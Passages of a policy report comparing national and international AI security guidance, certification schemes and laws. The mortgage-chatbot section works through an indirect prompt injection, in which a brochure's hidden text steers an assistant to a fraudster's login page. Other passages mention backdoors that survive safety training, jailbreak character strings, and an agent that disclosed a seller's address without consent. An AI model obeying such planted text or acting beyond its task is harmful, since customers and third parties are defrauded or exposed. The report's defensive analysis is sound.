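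ETSI's most useful rule on third-party models allows an operator to use a badly documented or poorly secured model only if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk, adds controls and shares the explanation with users. This would probably discourage some bad choices, since few managers want to justify in writing using an undocumented model to save money. ETSI also requires companies to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. The Australian supply-chain guidance has better practical advice on model files, such as choosing a format that cannot run hidden instructions.

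All of these checks can miss a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report backdoors that survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. They also describe a method, so far theoretical, for planting a backdoor that no test could detect. A buyer can't rule out a backdoor by repeating the supplier's evaluations, but can reduce the risk by choosing a trustworthy supplier.

### One poisoned brochure in five sets of guidance

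Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website, using a model that runs on a vendor's computers. When a customer asks a question, the bank's software searches a folder of internal documents and sends the model the question and the most relevant documents. A fraudster posing as a mortgage broker has emailed the bank a brochure, and an employee has saved it in that folder. The brochure contains an instruction in white text for any AI assistant reading it to send customers to a "new login page", which belongs to the fraudster.

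Vassilev and colleagues would classify this as indirect prompt injection that violates the system's integrity, by an attacker who controls a resource the model reads. They note that such attacks often harm the system's legitimate user, here the customer. They also describe research in which a single poisoned document was enough to control a system's answers, so the attack can work even if every other document in the folder is clean.

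The main steps for the bank would be roughly these:

| Guidance | What the bank would do |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore | Treat the brochure as untrusted, filter inputs for injected instructions, have someone review the logs, and accept or reduce the remaining risk |
| Australia | Record where the brochure came from, quarantine it until tests are complete, settle duties in the vendor's contract, and keep the chatbot away from sensitive tasks |
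| Japan | Check and label the brochure, tell the model not to obey labelled text, check each answer, and limit which documents the chatbot can reach |
| ETSI | Assess the vendor, grant only necessary permissions, test before launch, keep logs, and tell customers about threats the vendor could not resolve |
| NIST taxonomy | Filter or mark outside text, and design the system on the assumption that some injections will succeed |

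The bank can first stop the attack when the employee saves the brochure. Hashes and signatures would not help, because the file is exactly what the fraudster sent. Quarantine could work if the automated tests look for invisible text. The Australian data guidance would also help the bank find out afterwards who added the file.

The bank could easily skip these checks because the folder is its own. Japan's ministry tells providers to check outside data, but an employee may reasonably consider a file on the bank's server internal. Singapore's taint tracing corrects that mistake by treating the brochure as untrusted wherever anyone saves it. This method, from the Addendum on agents, works just as well for a chatbot that only answers questions. The bank could also easily overlook ETSI's rule on checking data, because it refers to designing the model, which the bank did not do.

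If the brochure reaches the model, the bank has to rely partly on the model's judgment. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the difficulty to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally reliable separation. The labels that Japan's ministry recommends approximate this separation, and the vendor can train the model to respect them.

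The bank can intervene more effectively by filtering the model's reply. It knows its own web addresses, so a short program can delete every other link before the customer sees the reply. This works even if the trick has completely succeeded on the model. Japan's guidance leads most directly to this control, because it tells providers to check outputs. The control also fits NIST's advice to assume that the model will sometimes fail. The program would not catch a reply that told customers to ring the fraudster, so the bank would need a similar rule for telephone numbers.

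The folder also creates a danger that doesn't depend on hidden instructions. If it contains staff-only documents, a customer may be able to get the text just by asking for it, as researchers have done with other systems that look up documents. ETSI's requirement to limit permissions matters most here. Japan's ministry gives more detail, but its in-house example relies on employees' departments and ranks, which customers don't have, and the chatbot in its public example reads no internal documents. The simplest solution is a separate folder containing only documents the bank would be willing to publish, with a rule about who may add to it.

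ETSI requires developers that know of a security threat they cannot resolve to tell operators, who must then tell users. The other texts have no obvious equivalent. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the vendor would have to disclose it to the bank, and the bank would have to warn its customers. A general warning will not do much to protect a customer looking at a link in the bank's own chat window. The vendor's disclosure is more useful because the bank can design the system with the threat in mind.

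An American bank would find a very good explanation of this attack in NIST's guidance but no finished set of controls. The chatbot falls under the planned overlay for language-model assistants, for which NIST had not listed even an outline. By contrast, a chatbot built on an outside provider's model is one of the main scenarios in Sotiropoulos's guide.

### Who borrowed from whom

The documents resemble one another partly because they draw on the same sources. Singapore's agency used the joint guidelines of November 2023, which included ideas from London, along with MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and NIST. Sotiropoulos then listed both Singapore documents as references for the British guide, alongside the joint guidelines, the NSA's deployment advice and the same catalogues.

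ETSI names its sources for each principle, which makes its borrowing easier to trace. It cites the OWASP AI Exchange for ten of the thirteen principles and the joint guidelines for seven. It cites the Australian Signals Directorate for three, but uses the Directorate's 2023 introduction for the general public, not one of its more detailed publications. It cites nothing from Singapore or Japan. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, likewise describes the standard as building on the joint guidelines and the UK Code.

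The presence or absence of a citation doesn't prove whether an idea came from a particular text. For example, it's unclear whether Britain took the idea of a disposal stage from Singapore. Singapore published its guideline on disposal three months before the British Code, and the joint guidelines had no such stage. But ETSI gives no source for its disposal principle, and it matches its phases to a 2022 international standard that already ends with retirement. Security teams were also wiping old disks long before there was any guidance on AI.

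The American taxonomy has ties to the British texts. One of its authors works at the UK AI Security Institute, and Vassilev and colleagues cite the machine-learning principles of Britain's NCSC when they recommend designing a system on the assumption that its model may leak data or take harmful actions. The NCSC also led the joint guidelines that Singapore, Australia and Japan signed. If all these bodies recommend limiting what a model can access, their agreement is weaker evidence for that control than if each had reached the conclusion independently.

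Borrowing from earlier guidance can also carry over outdated material. ETSI's standard dates from December 2025 but cites the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, which Vassilev and colleagues had replaced nine months earlier. The standard covers prompt injection and agents only briefly, which may be partly because its sources were written when most people were worried about poisoned training data.

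The agreement between these texts mainly shows that the agencies share sources and consider the same measures sensible. It is much weaker evidence that the measures work. ETSI's 25 references are laws, standards, official guidance, company frameworks and similar material, and none is a study of what happened to organisations that adopted a control. The NIST taxonomy draws on a large body of experiments, but many of them show defences failing.

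Limiting a chatbot's permissions would deserve as much confidence if only one agency recommended it, because the limits protect a confidential file whatever a brochure tells the chatbot to do. Filters and system prompts offer no comparable guarantee, so a bank should not be very reassured that several national texts include them. The bank would learn more by putting a brochure with harmless test instructions in its own folder and asking the chatbot about mortgages.

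## How the guidance takes effect: certification, procurement and law

None of the advice obliges a bank to test its chatbot with a harmless brochure. Singapore's Guidelines, Australia's publications and Japan's technical guideline are all voluntary. Advice becomes harder to ignore when assessors certify the organisations that follow it, when customers write it into contracts, or when a law requires it. In late 2026 the three countries stood roughly as follows, from the weakest route to the strongest:

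| Route | Singapore | Australia | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Guidelines, Companion Guide and Addendum | The Australian Signals Directorate's publications | Technical guideline, attack catalogue, AI Guidelines for Business |
| Certification or assessment | Two marks that have covered AI since April 2025 | Assessments against the government's security manual | A general scheme for cloud services |
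| Condition of government use or a contract | Customers can ask suppliers for a mark | Federal departments must apply the manual and pass requirements on to suppliers | Government guideline on buying and using generative AI |
| Legal duty | Some security firms and all owners of critical infrastructure must obtain a mark | General security duties for critical infrastructure | An AI law without penalties, and general duties for infrastructure |

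Singapore has connected certification, procurement and law most closely. It began with voluntary certification marks, extended them to cover AI, and then made one compulsory for the organisations whose failure would do the most damage.

### Singapore's certification marks

The Cyber Security Agency appoints private certification bodies to assess organisations for two marks, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust, which date from 2022. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Certification for Organisations* recommends Cyber Essentials to small organisations and Cyber Trust to larger ones that want to match their security measures to their risks. On 15 April 2025, six months after it published the Guidelines, the agency extended both marks to cloud services, operational technology and AI (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CSA's Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include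 Cloud Security*, 2025).

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), the scheme text for the smaller mark, assumes that an applicant uses AI from a vendor and does not train its own models. The applicant first assesses itself against a list. A certification body then checks the result, for instance by inspecting documents, and may use its professional judgement about what suits the business. The applicant must meet every requirement, and the certificate lasts two years.

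The scheme separates requirements from recommendations in the same way as the ETSI standard. The main requirements for AI are these:

- *List the tools.* The inventory of software has to include any AI tool in use, even a free one. The aim is to find "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval.
- *List the data.* The organisation records which important data sets are "used as input to AI tools or services within the organisation", and which ones its key AI tools produce.
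- *Check what goes in and comes out.* It assesses what harm a leak of the inputs could do, reviews inputs for manipulation, and reviews outputs for manipulation or hallucination.
- *Control disclosure.* It takes measures to control which data employees put into public AI services and into its own.
- *Keep logs.* It has to "enable audit logs for its AI tools and services if such logging is supported".
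- *Report problems.* Employees have to report "AI security concerns or unexpected AI behaviour".
- *Plan for incidents.* The response plan has to include an incident involving AI, such as an employee giving confidential information to an outside service.

The Guidelines let the owner decide whether to keep logs, but an applicant for the mark must keep them if its tools can. The exception for tools that can't makes sense because a firm with five staff can't make a vendor add logging. But it also lets a firm choose a tool without logging and still pass.

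An assessor can check most of these requirements fairly easily, such as whether the chatbot is in the inventory. The review of output integrity is harder to assess because the scheme does not specify how many answers someone should read. None of the AI requirements mentions prompt injection by name, although a review of inputs could include looking for planted instructions. The general rules for backups and software updates apply to AI unchanged. They only recommend testing an update before installing it, which is a weakness because an update can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

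Covering AI is also optional. Each certificate states its scope, which must include at least one of conventional security, cloud, operational technology and AI, and can be limited to one department or location. An accounting firm could therefore display the mark while its staff paste clients' tax returns into a chatbot that no assessor examined under the AI requirements. If the certificate covers conventional security, the firm would still have to list all its software. Customers who care about AI have to read the statement of scope as well as look for the mark.

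Cyber Trust, the mark for larger companies, has more requirements than Cyber Essentials. Its five tiers, from Supporter to Advocate, cover 10, 13, 19, 21 and 22 subjects, according to an infographic from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Applicants must work through a list of risk scenarios to decide which tier suits them and how to treat each risk. One scenario added in 2025 covers an attack that Cyber Essentials does not name, in which someone injects malicious prompts into a language model that the organisation uses.

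Neither mark certifies a product. A software firm can have its development process assessed, but a customer can't infer from the certificate that the firm's assistant for handling claims will resist instructions hidden in an email.

### Cost, uptake and pressure from customers

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore pays up to 70% of the cost for small and medium-sized businesses to hire a security consultant, who works with the firm as a part-time chief information security officer. The agency's announcement doesn't include a price for the consultant or the assessment, so a small firm can't tell from the subsidy alone what it would pay. The firm's staff also have to spend time on inventories and plans.

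Tan (2025), the senior minister of state for digital development, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How* that more than 500 organisations had at least the smaller mark when the agency extended the scheme. That was about three years after the marks began, and 500 is a very small share of Singapore's businesses. All of those organisations earned their certificates before the AI requirements existed, so the figure indicates how many firms seek a voluntary mark, even with a subsidy, but not how many have had their use of AI assessed.

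Customers can increase the number of certified organisations. The scheme recommends that certified organisations set minimum security requirements for contractors who handle confidential data, and mentions Cyber Essentials as one way to meet them. If a certified hospital sets such requirements for its billing company, and the billing company does the same for a software supplier, the requirements can spread down the supply chain without any law. Tan also mentioned certified firms in Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and the Middle East, so the requirements can spread across borders too.

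The government is the most influential customer. In April 2025 the agency was considering whether to require a mark from vendors with access to sensitive data before they could bid for government contracts or obtain a licence. It applied the requirement to licences first. Companies in Singapore need a licence to test other organisations' defences by attacking them, or to monitor clients' networks for intruders. Since February 2026 they have also needed the third Cyber Trust tier, with a grace period until 31 December 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026). Most of the 17 responses to the consultation welcomed the change.

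Starting with these companies makes sense because an intruder in one monitoring firm could reach all its clients. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's register of licensed firms, *Business Entity Licensee* (2026), offers some evidence of uptake. In August, four months before the deadline, it listed more than a dozen monitoring firms at the highest tier "or equivalent", although the licence requires only the third tier. One of them was CrowdStrike, which had commented on Singapore's advice on agents. Some of these firms may have been certified before the rule, so we can't tell from the list how many acted because of it. Security companies are also the easiest group to certify, since they already employ people who know how to meet the requirements.

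### Accrediting the people who test AI

Singapore's marks certify an organisation without testing its AI system. For example, an assessor can confirm that a clinic has a plan for a faulty chatbot, but someone else has to test whether the chatbot is faulty. On 14 October 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator for telecommunications and media, announced a scheme to help businesses find competent testers.

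The AI Verify Foundation runs the scheme. It examines each testing firm's technical ability, operations and finances, and accreditation lasts one year. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each is accredited only for particular kinds of test. A firm that is good at checking a chatbot's answers might not know how to test an agent that moves money, so a buyer should check that the accreditation covers the kind of test needed.

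The scheme's stated subject is safety and reliability. Some tests will overlap with security, since an agent that reveals an address to a stranger has leaked data whether or not the stranger tricked it. But an accredited tester could check an agent thoroughly for mistakes without attacking it as a determined fraudster would, so buyers worried about prompt injection need to ask for a test of it.

IMDA published a testing guide for agents on the same day. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers are to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final answer. This matters for security because a manipulated agent can send a document to an outsider and still produce a good summary of it. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that, while handling an online sale,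 told the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

The third announcement was about attacks made with AI. A taskforce of more than 20 people from telecommunications, media, security and AI will advise those industries on how to defend themselves, and should report in the first half of 2027.

Accreditation gives businesses a shortlist of testers, but it neither requires anyone to hire one nor sets a pass mark for AI systems. Two accredited firms could test the same assistant differently, and its owner could launch it even after a poor result.

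### Government departments and their suppliers

Governments can give orders to their own departments much more easily than to private companies. Australia relies on this route most.

The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the *Information Security Manual*, a catalogue of security controls that it revises several times a year. In 2024 it added two controls for applications built on language models. The first is for developers to deal with OWASP's ten main risks for such applications. The second is to check the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. Some attackers add a string of near-random characters to a prompt to make the model's safeguards more likely to fail. Such strings have very high perplexity, so a program can detect and reject them.

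The second control is unusually precise for official advice, and an assessor could test it in an afternoon. But its coverage is narrow, because an instruction in ordinary English, such as the hidden line in a mortgage broker's brochure, has low perplexity and would pass. The first control covers far more, but the developer decides what counts as dealing with each risk. Much of the manual's protection for an AI system comes from its general controls on access, logging and patches.

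Under its own terms, the manual is binding only where a law or a lawful direction requires compliance. The *Protective Security Policy Framework*, maintained by the Department of Home Affairs, imposes that requirement on the federal government. Departments and most other federal agencies must follow the framework, which includes applying the manual to their systems according to risk. Government-owned corporations can follow the framework as good practice, and state governments have their own rules.

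The manual applies to a private company when it sells to a federal department. A cloud provider that wants to host government data usually hires an assessor from the Directorate's Infosec Registered Assessors Program. The assessor reports how well the service meets the manual's controls but does not certify the service, and the department decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Companies with no government customers do not have to follow the manual or hire an assessor, and neither do the small businesses that the Directorate advised in January 2026.

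Orders under the framework can take effect quickly. On 4 February 2025, about two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a widely noticed model, Home Affairs directed federal bodies to remove the company's products from their systems and block new installations. The direction controlled which suppliers' systems federal bodies could use, but did not make any AI system more secure. In its supply-chain guidance, the Directorate asks private companies only to consider who controls a model's publisher.

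Japan's government has a guideline for how it buys and uses generative AI. It adopted the first version in May 2025 and a revision on 12 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. Each ministry has a Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for its generative AI from planning and purchase through operation and any incidents.

If a ministry wants an assistant that drafts decisions on benefit claims, the officer and the staff planning the project use an assessment tool to classify its risk. If the project is likely to be high-risk, the officer reports it to a central advisory board, along with its purpose, the measures against the risks and a plan for quality assurance. Someone outside the project therefore sees the plan early, when it is still easy to remove the assistant's access to records it doesn't need. The guideline covers AI risk in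 general, including errors and legal problems, so a project could receive careful attention to fairness and much less to prompt injection.

The guideline affects suppliers through the ministries' questions and contract terms. Japan also keeps a register, known as ISMAP, of cloud services that have passed a security assessment, and in principle ministries choose from it. Neither the guideline nor the register covers the insurer from the earlier Japanese example, which buys its claims assistant from a private software firm and has to write its own conditions.

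American federal agencies work under similar arrangements. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires them to protect their systems, using controls they select from NIST's SP 800-53. An agency's chatbot already needs those general controls, even though NIST has not finished the versions adapted to AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office added two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, provide human oversight and stop using systems that do not meet the requirements. Under M-25-22, which covers purchases, agencies must write contracts that prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. A large agency can insist on such a term, but the five-person bookkeeping firm in Australia's guide for small business has to look for a setting that keeps its data out of training.

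### Singapore's code for critical infrastructure

On 29 July 2026 Singapore's Commissioner of Cybersecurity issued a new Cybersecurity Code of Practice for owners of critical information infrastructure in eleven sectors, including energy, water, banking, healthcare and government. It is the strongest of the Singaporean texts. The Cybersecurity Act requires the owners to comply, as Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026) explains. Most new duties apply from 29 July 2027.

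AI was one of the main reasons for the revision, mostly because of its use in attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) explains that attackers can use advanced AI to find software flaws sooner, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. It also mentions skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time. Lee's *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that one such group, UNC3886, had attacked Singapore's four major telecommunications companies.

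Most of the duties therefore help an owner resist attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. Their effect on the owner's own AI systems is more indirect:

| Duty | Main purpose | Effect on the owner's own AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole board oversees cyber risk, trains every year and receives a threat briefing every six months | Make directors accountable for money and priorities | Depends on whether anyone raises the subject |
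| Controls on other systems that connect to the essential ones | Close side entrances | Strong, if an AI system is connected |
| A crisis exercise every year | Practise the response | Depends on the scenario |
| Help with deploying the agency's detection tools | Find hidden intruders | Slight |
| The highest Cyber Trust tier | Raise security across the organisation | Includes risk scenarios about AI |

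The second row could matter a good deal because the 2022 code's mandatory requirements applied only to the essential systems themselves. Suppose a power company uses an AI system to predict faults from turbine data. That system is not designated as critical, but it exchanges data with one that is. Under the new code, the company has to list the AI system, give each account only the privileges it needs, protect privileged accounts with multi-factor authentication, put the system in a separate part of the network and patch it promptly. It also has to block unauthorised outbound connections. If a planted instruction made the AI system try to send turbine data to an outside server, that block could stop the theft.

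The company must also report suspicious activity on connected systems to the agency, a requirement that previously applied only to the essential systems. These reports might eventually give Singapore better evidence of how often attackers target AI in critical sectors.

None of these requires a company to test a model for backdoors, check the source of its training data or filter prompts. A company could meet the controls on connected systems while using an AI model that had a backdoor from the start. The requirement for a Cyber Trust mark comes closest to requiring such checks. Existing owners have until 31 December 2027 to reach the top tier of the mark or its equivalent, and new owners have 24 months from their designation. The companies that audit them need the same tier, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information gives their deadline as the end of 2026.

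The mark is meant for the rest of the organisation, since the code already covers the essential systems. According to Stephenson Harwood, it has to cover governance, risk management and the systems that the owner uses to deliver its products and services. An AI system that schedules a port's cranes would presumably count as one of these systems, so the owner would have to consider the prompt injection scenario. Considering a risk is a lighter duty than passing a test, and how demanding it is in practice will depend on the assessors.

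Lee reported that operators would need to use a Singaporean detection tool developed by a centre in the defence ministry. According to Stephenson Harwood, an owner only has to help deploy such tools if the Commissioner asks. Stephenson Harwood's account is the better guide for an owner deciding what to buy in 2026, because it follows the code's wording.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also planned a binding code for essential systems that run in the cloud, with companion guides from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. By late July its list, *Codes of Practice*, contained only the general code. The cloud code could affect AI because many organisations access their models through those three providers.

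Singapore may add further duties. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that the government was considering stronger protection as AI systems become more autonomous, according to the minister, Josephine Teo. Australia had already had an attack by an unsupervised AI agent on a government agency, but no one had reported one in Singapore by then, so Singapore has the advantage that it can write rules before its first reported case.

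### Laws in Australia, Japan and the European Union

Australia's main infrastructure law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, requires operators of many essential services to keep a risk management programme, follow a recognised cyber security framework and report serious incidents, within 12 hours in the most urgent cases. These duties cover an AI system in a power station like any other computer there, but they include no controls written for AI. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI.

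Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. It created an AI headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December. The Act is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. Businesses that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give businesses guidance and advice, but it can't fine a company under the Act for having an insecure system.

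The Act still gives the voluntary guidance some support. A ministry that investigates an incident will want to know what the company did to prevent it, and MIC's technical guideline is an obvious benchmark. Most large Japanese companies would want to avoid public criticism from a ministry. This pressure probably works best on well-known domestic companies that deal with the government often, and less well on small foreign suppliers.

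The European Union has gone further. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their life. They have to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies it is whichever is lower.)

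These duties can apply to Asian companies. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk, so a Singaporean firm that sells one to European banks would have to comply. Systems that detect financial fraud are an explicit exception. The mortgage chatbot with the poisoned brochure would probably fall outside Article 15 too, as long as it only answered general questions. Organisations can therefore face serious attacks through AI systems that the strictest European rule doesn't cover.

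The word "appropriate" is no more useful to an engineer in the Act than in Singapore's Guidelines. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cyber security standard, prEN 18282, to specify what the duty requires. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, authorities will presume that providers following it meet the requirements it covers. Following the ETSI standard does not give providers this presumption.

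The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties mainly because the standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. In late 2026, the most demanding legal text on AI security therefore did not yet apply to the systems it was written for. The Act's security duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which covers protecting the models themselves, had applied since August 2025.

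### What the American companies promised

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments from the companies that build the largest models. Several of them signed a set of these commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

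The sequence is awkward because auditors will start work before anyone has settled the minimum they should check. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary commitment, though withdrawing after signing at the White House would embarrass it.

These promises could matter more than their modest legal status suggests, because many organisations in Singapore, Australia and Japan rent models from American companies and rely on what those companies tell them. With a published audit of how OpenAI or Google protects its models, every customer could answer some of their questions. An audit would be less useful if the report stayed confidential or covered safety but not security.

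### Whether to advise or to require

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that it can be written and updated quickly. Singapore finalised its draft advice on AI agents in eight months. By contrast, four years passed between editions of its binding code for infrastructure, and the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will first apply more than six years after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. A law that fixed the technical measures of 2021 would have done little about prompt injection, which hardly anyone had heard of then.

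However, speed depends partly on whom a rule addresses. Australia's binding order on DeepSeek took two weeks because the government was instructing its own departments about a single supplier. The details of a legal duty can also change without an amendment to the law. Singapore's infrastructure owners must hold the Cyber Trust mark, and the agency can update the mark's risk scenarios itself.

Voluntary advice can also suit very different organisations, which is why the Singapore agency did not prescribe measures. Compulsory rules are likely to cost small firms the most in proportion to their size, because a firm of any size needs someone to keep the records. Singapore now partly accounts for this by subsidising small firms and placing the duty on large ones.

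The first argument for legal duties concerns uptake. None of the three governments appears to have published a count of organisations that follow its AI security guidance, so the rate of uptake is unknown. The closest available measure is the 500 certificates in Singapore, which cover general security. They suggest that most firms will not seek even a subsidised mark unless a customer or regulator asks for it. Some uncertified firms may follow the advice without paying for an assessment, so the certificates may understate good practice.

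A requirement doesn't guarantee compliance either. Australia's security framework requires federal bodies to reach Maturity Level 2 in the Essential Eight. The Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* found that only 15% had reached it overall. The share was down from 25% a year earlier, after the Directorate made the levels stricter. These bodies had specialist staff, public money and a clear obligation, so a government that imposed detailed AI controls on every business should expect worse results, at least at first.

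No figure comparable to the Australian one is available for AI. The Australian framework made departments report, so the government could see the shortfall and decide what to do about it. Verification may be the stronger reason for duties, because a voluntary text gives its author no way to learn that readers have ignored it.

The evidence for compulsory rules is stronger for some measures than for others. An inventory of AI tools, working logs, limited permissions and quick reporting of incidents are useful against almost any attack, have changed little since 2023 and are fairly easy to check. Singapore's 2026 code already requires some of them for systems connected to essential services. A hospital in Sydney or an insurer in Tokyo can get them from its suppliers only by asking for them in a contract, and it would be sensible to ask before the contract is due for renewal. Methods for filtering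 prompts or detecting a poisoned model change quickly and often fail, so a law that prescribed one would soon oblige companies to pay for a defence attackers had learned to avoid.
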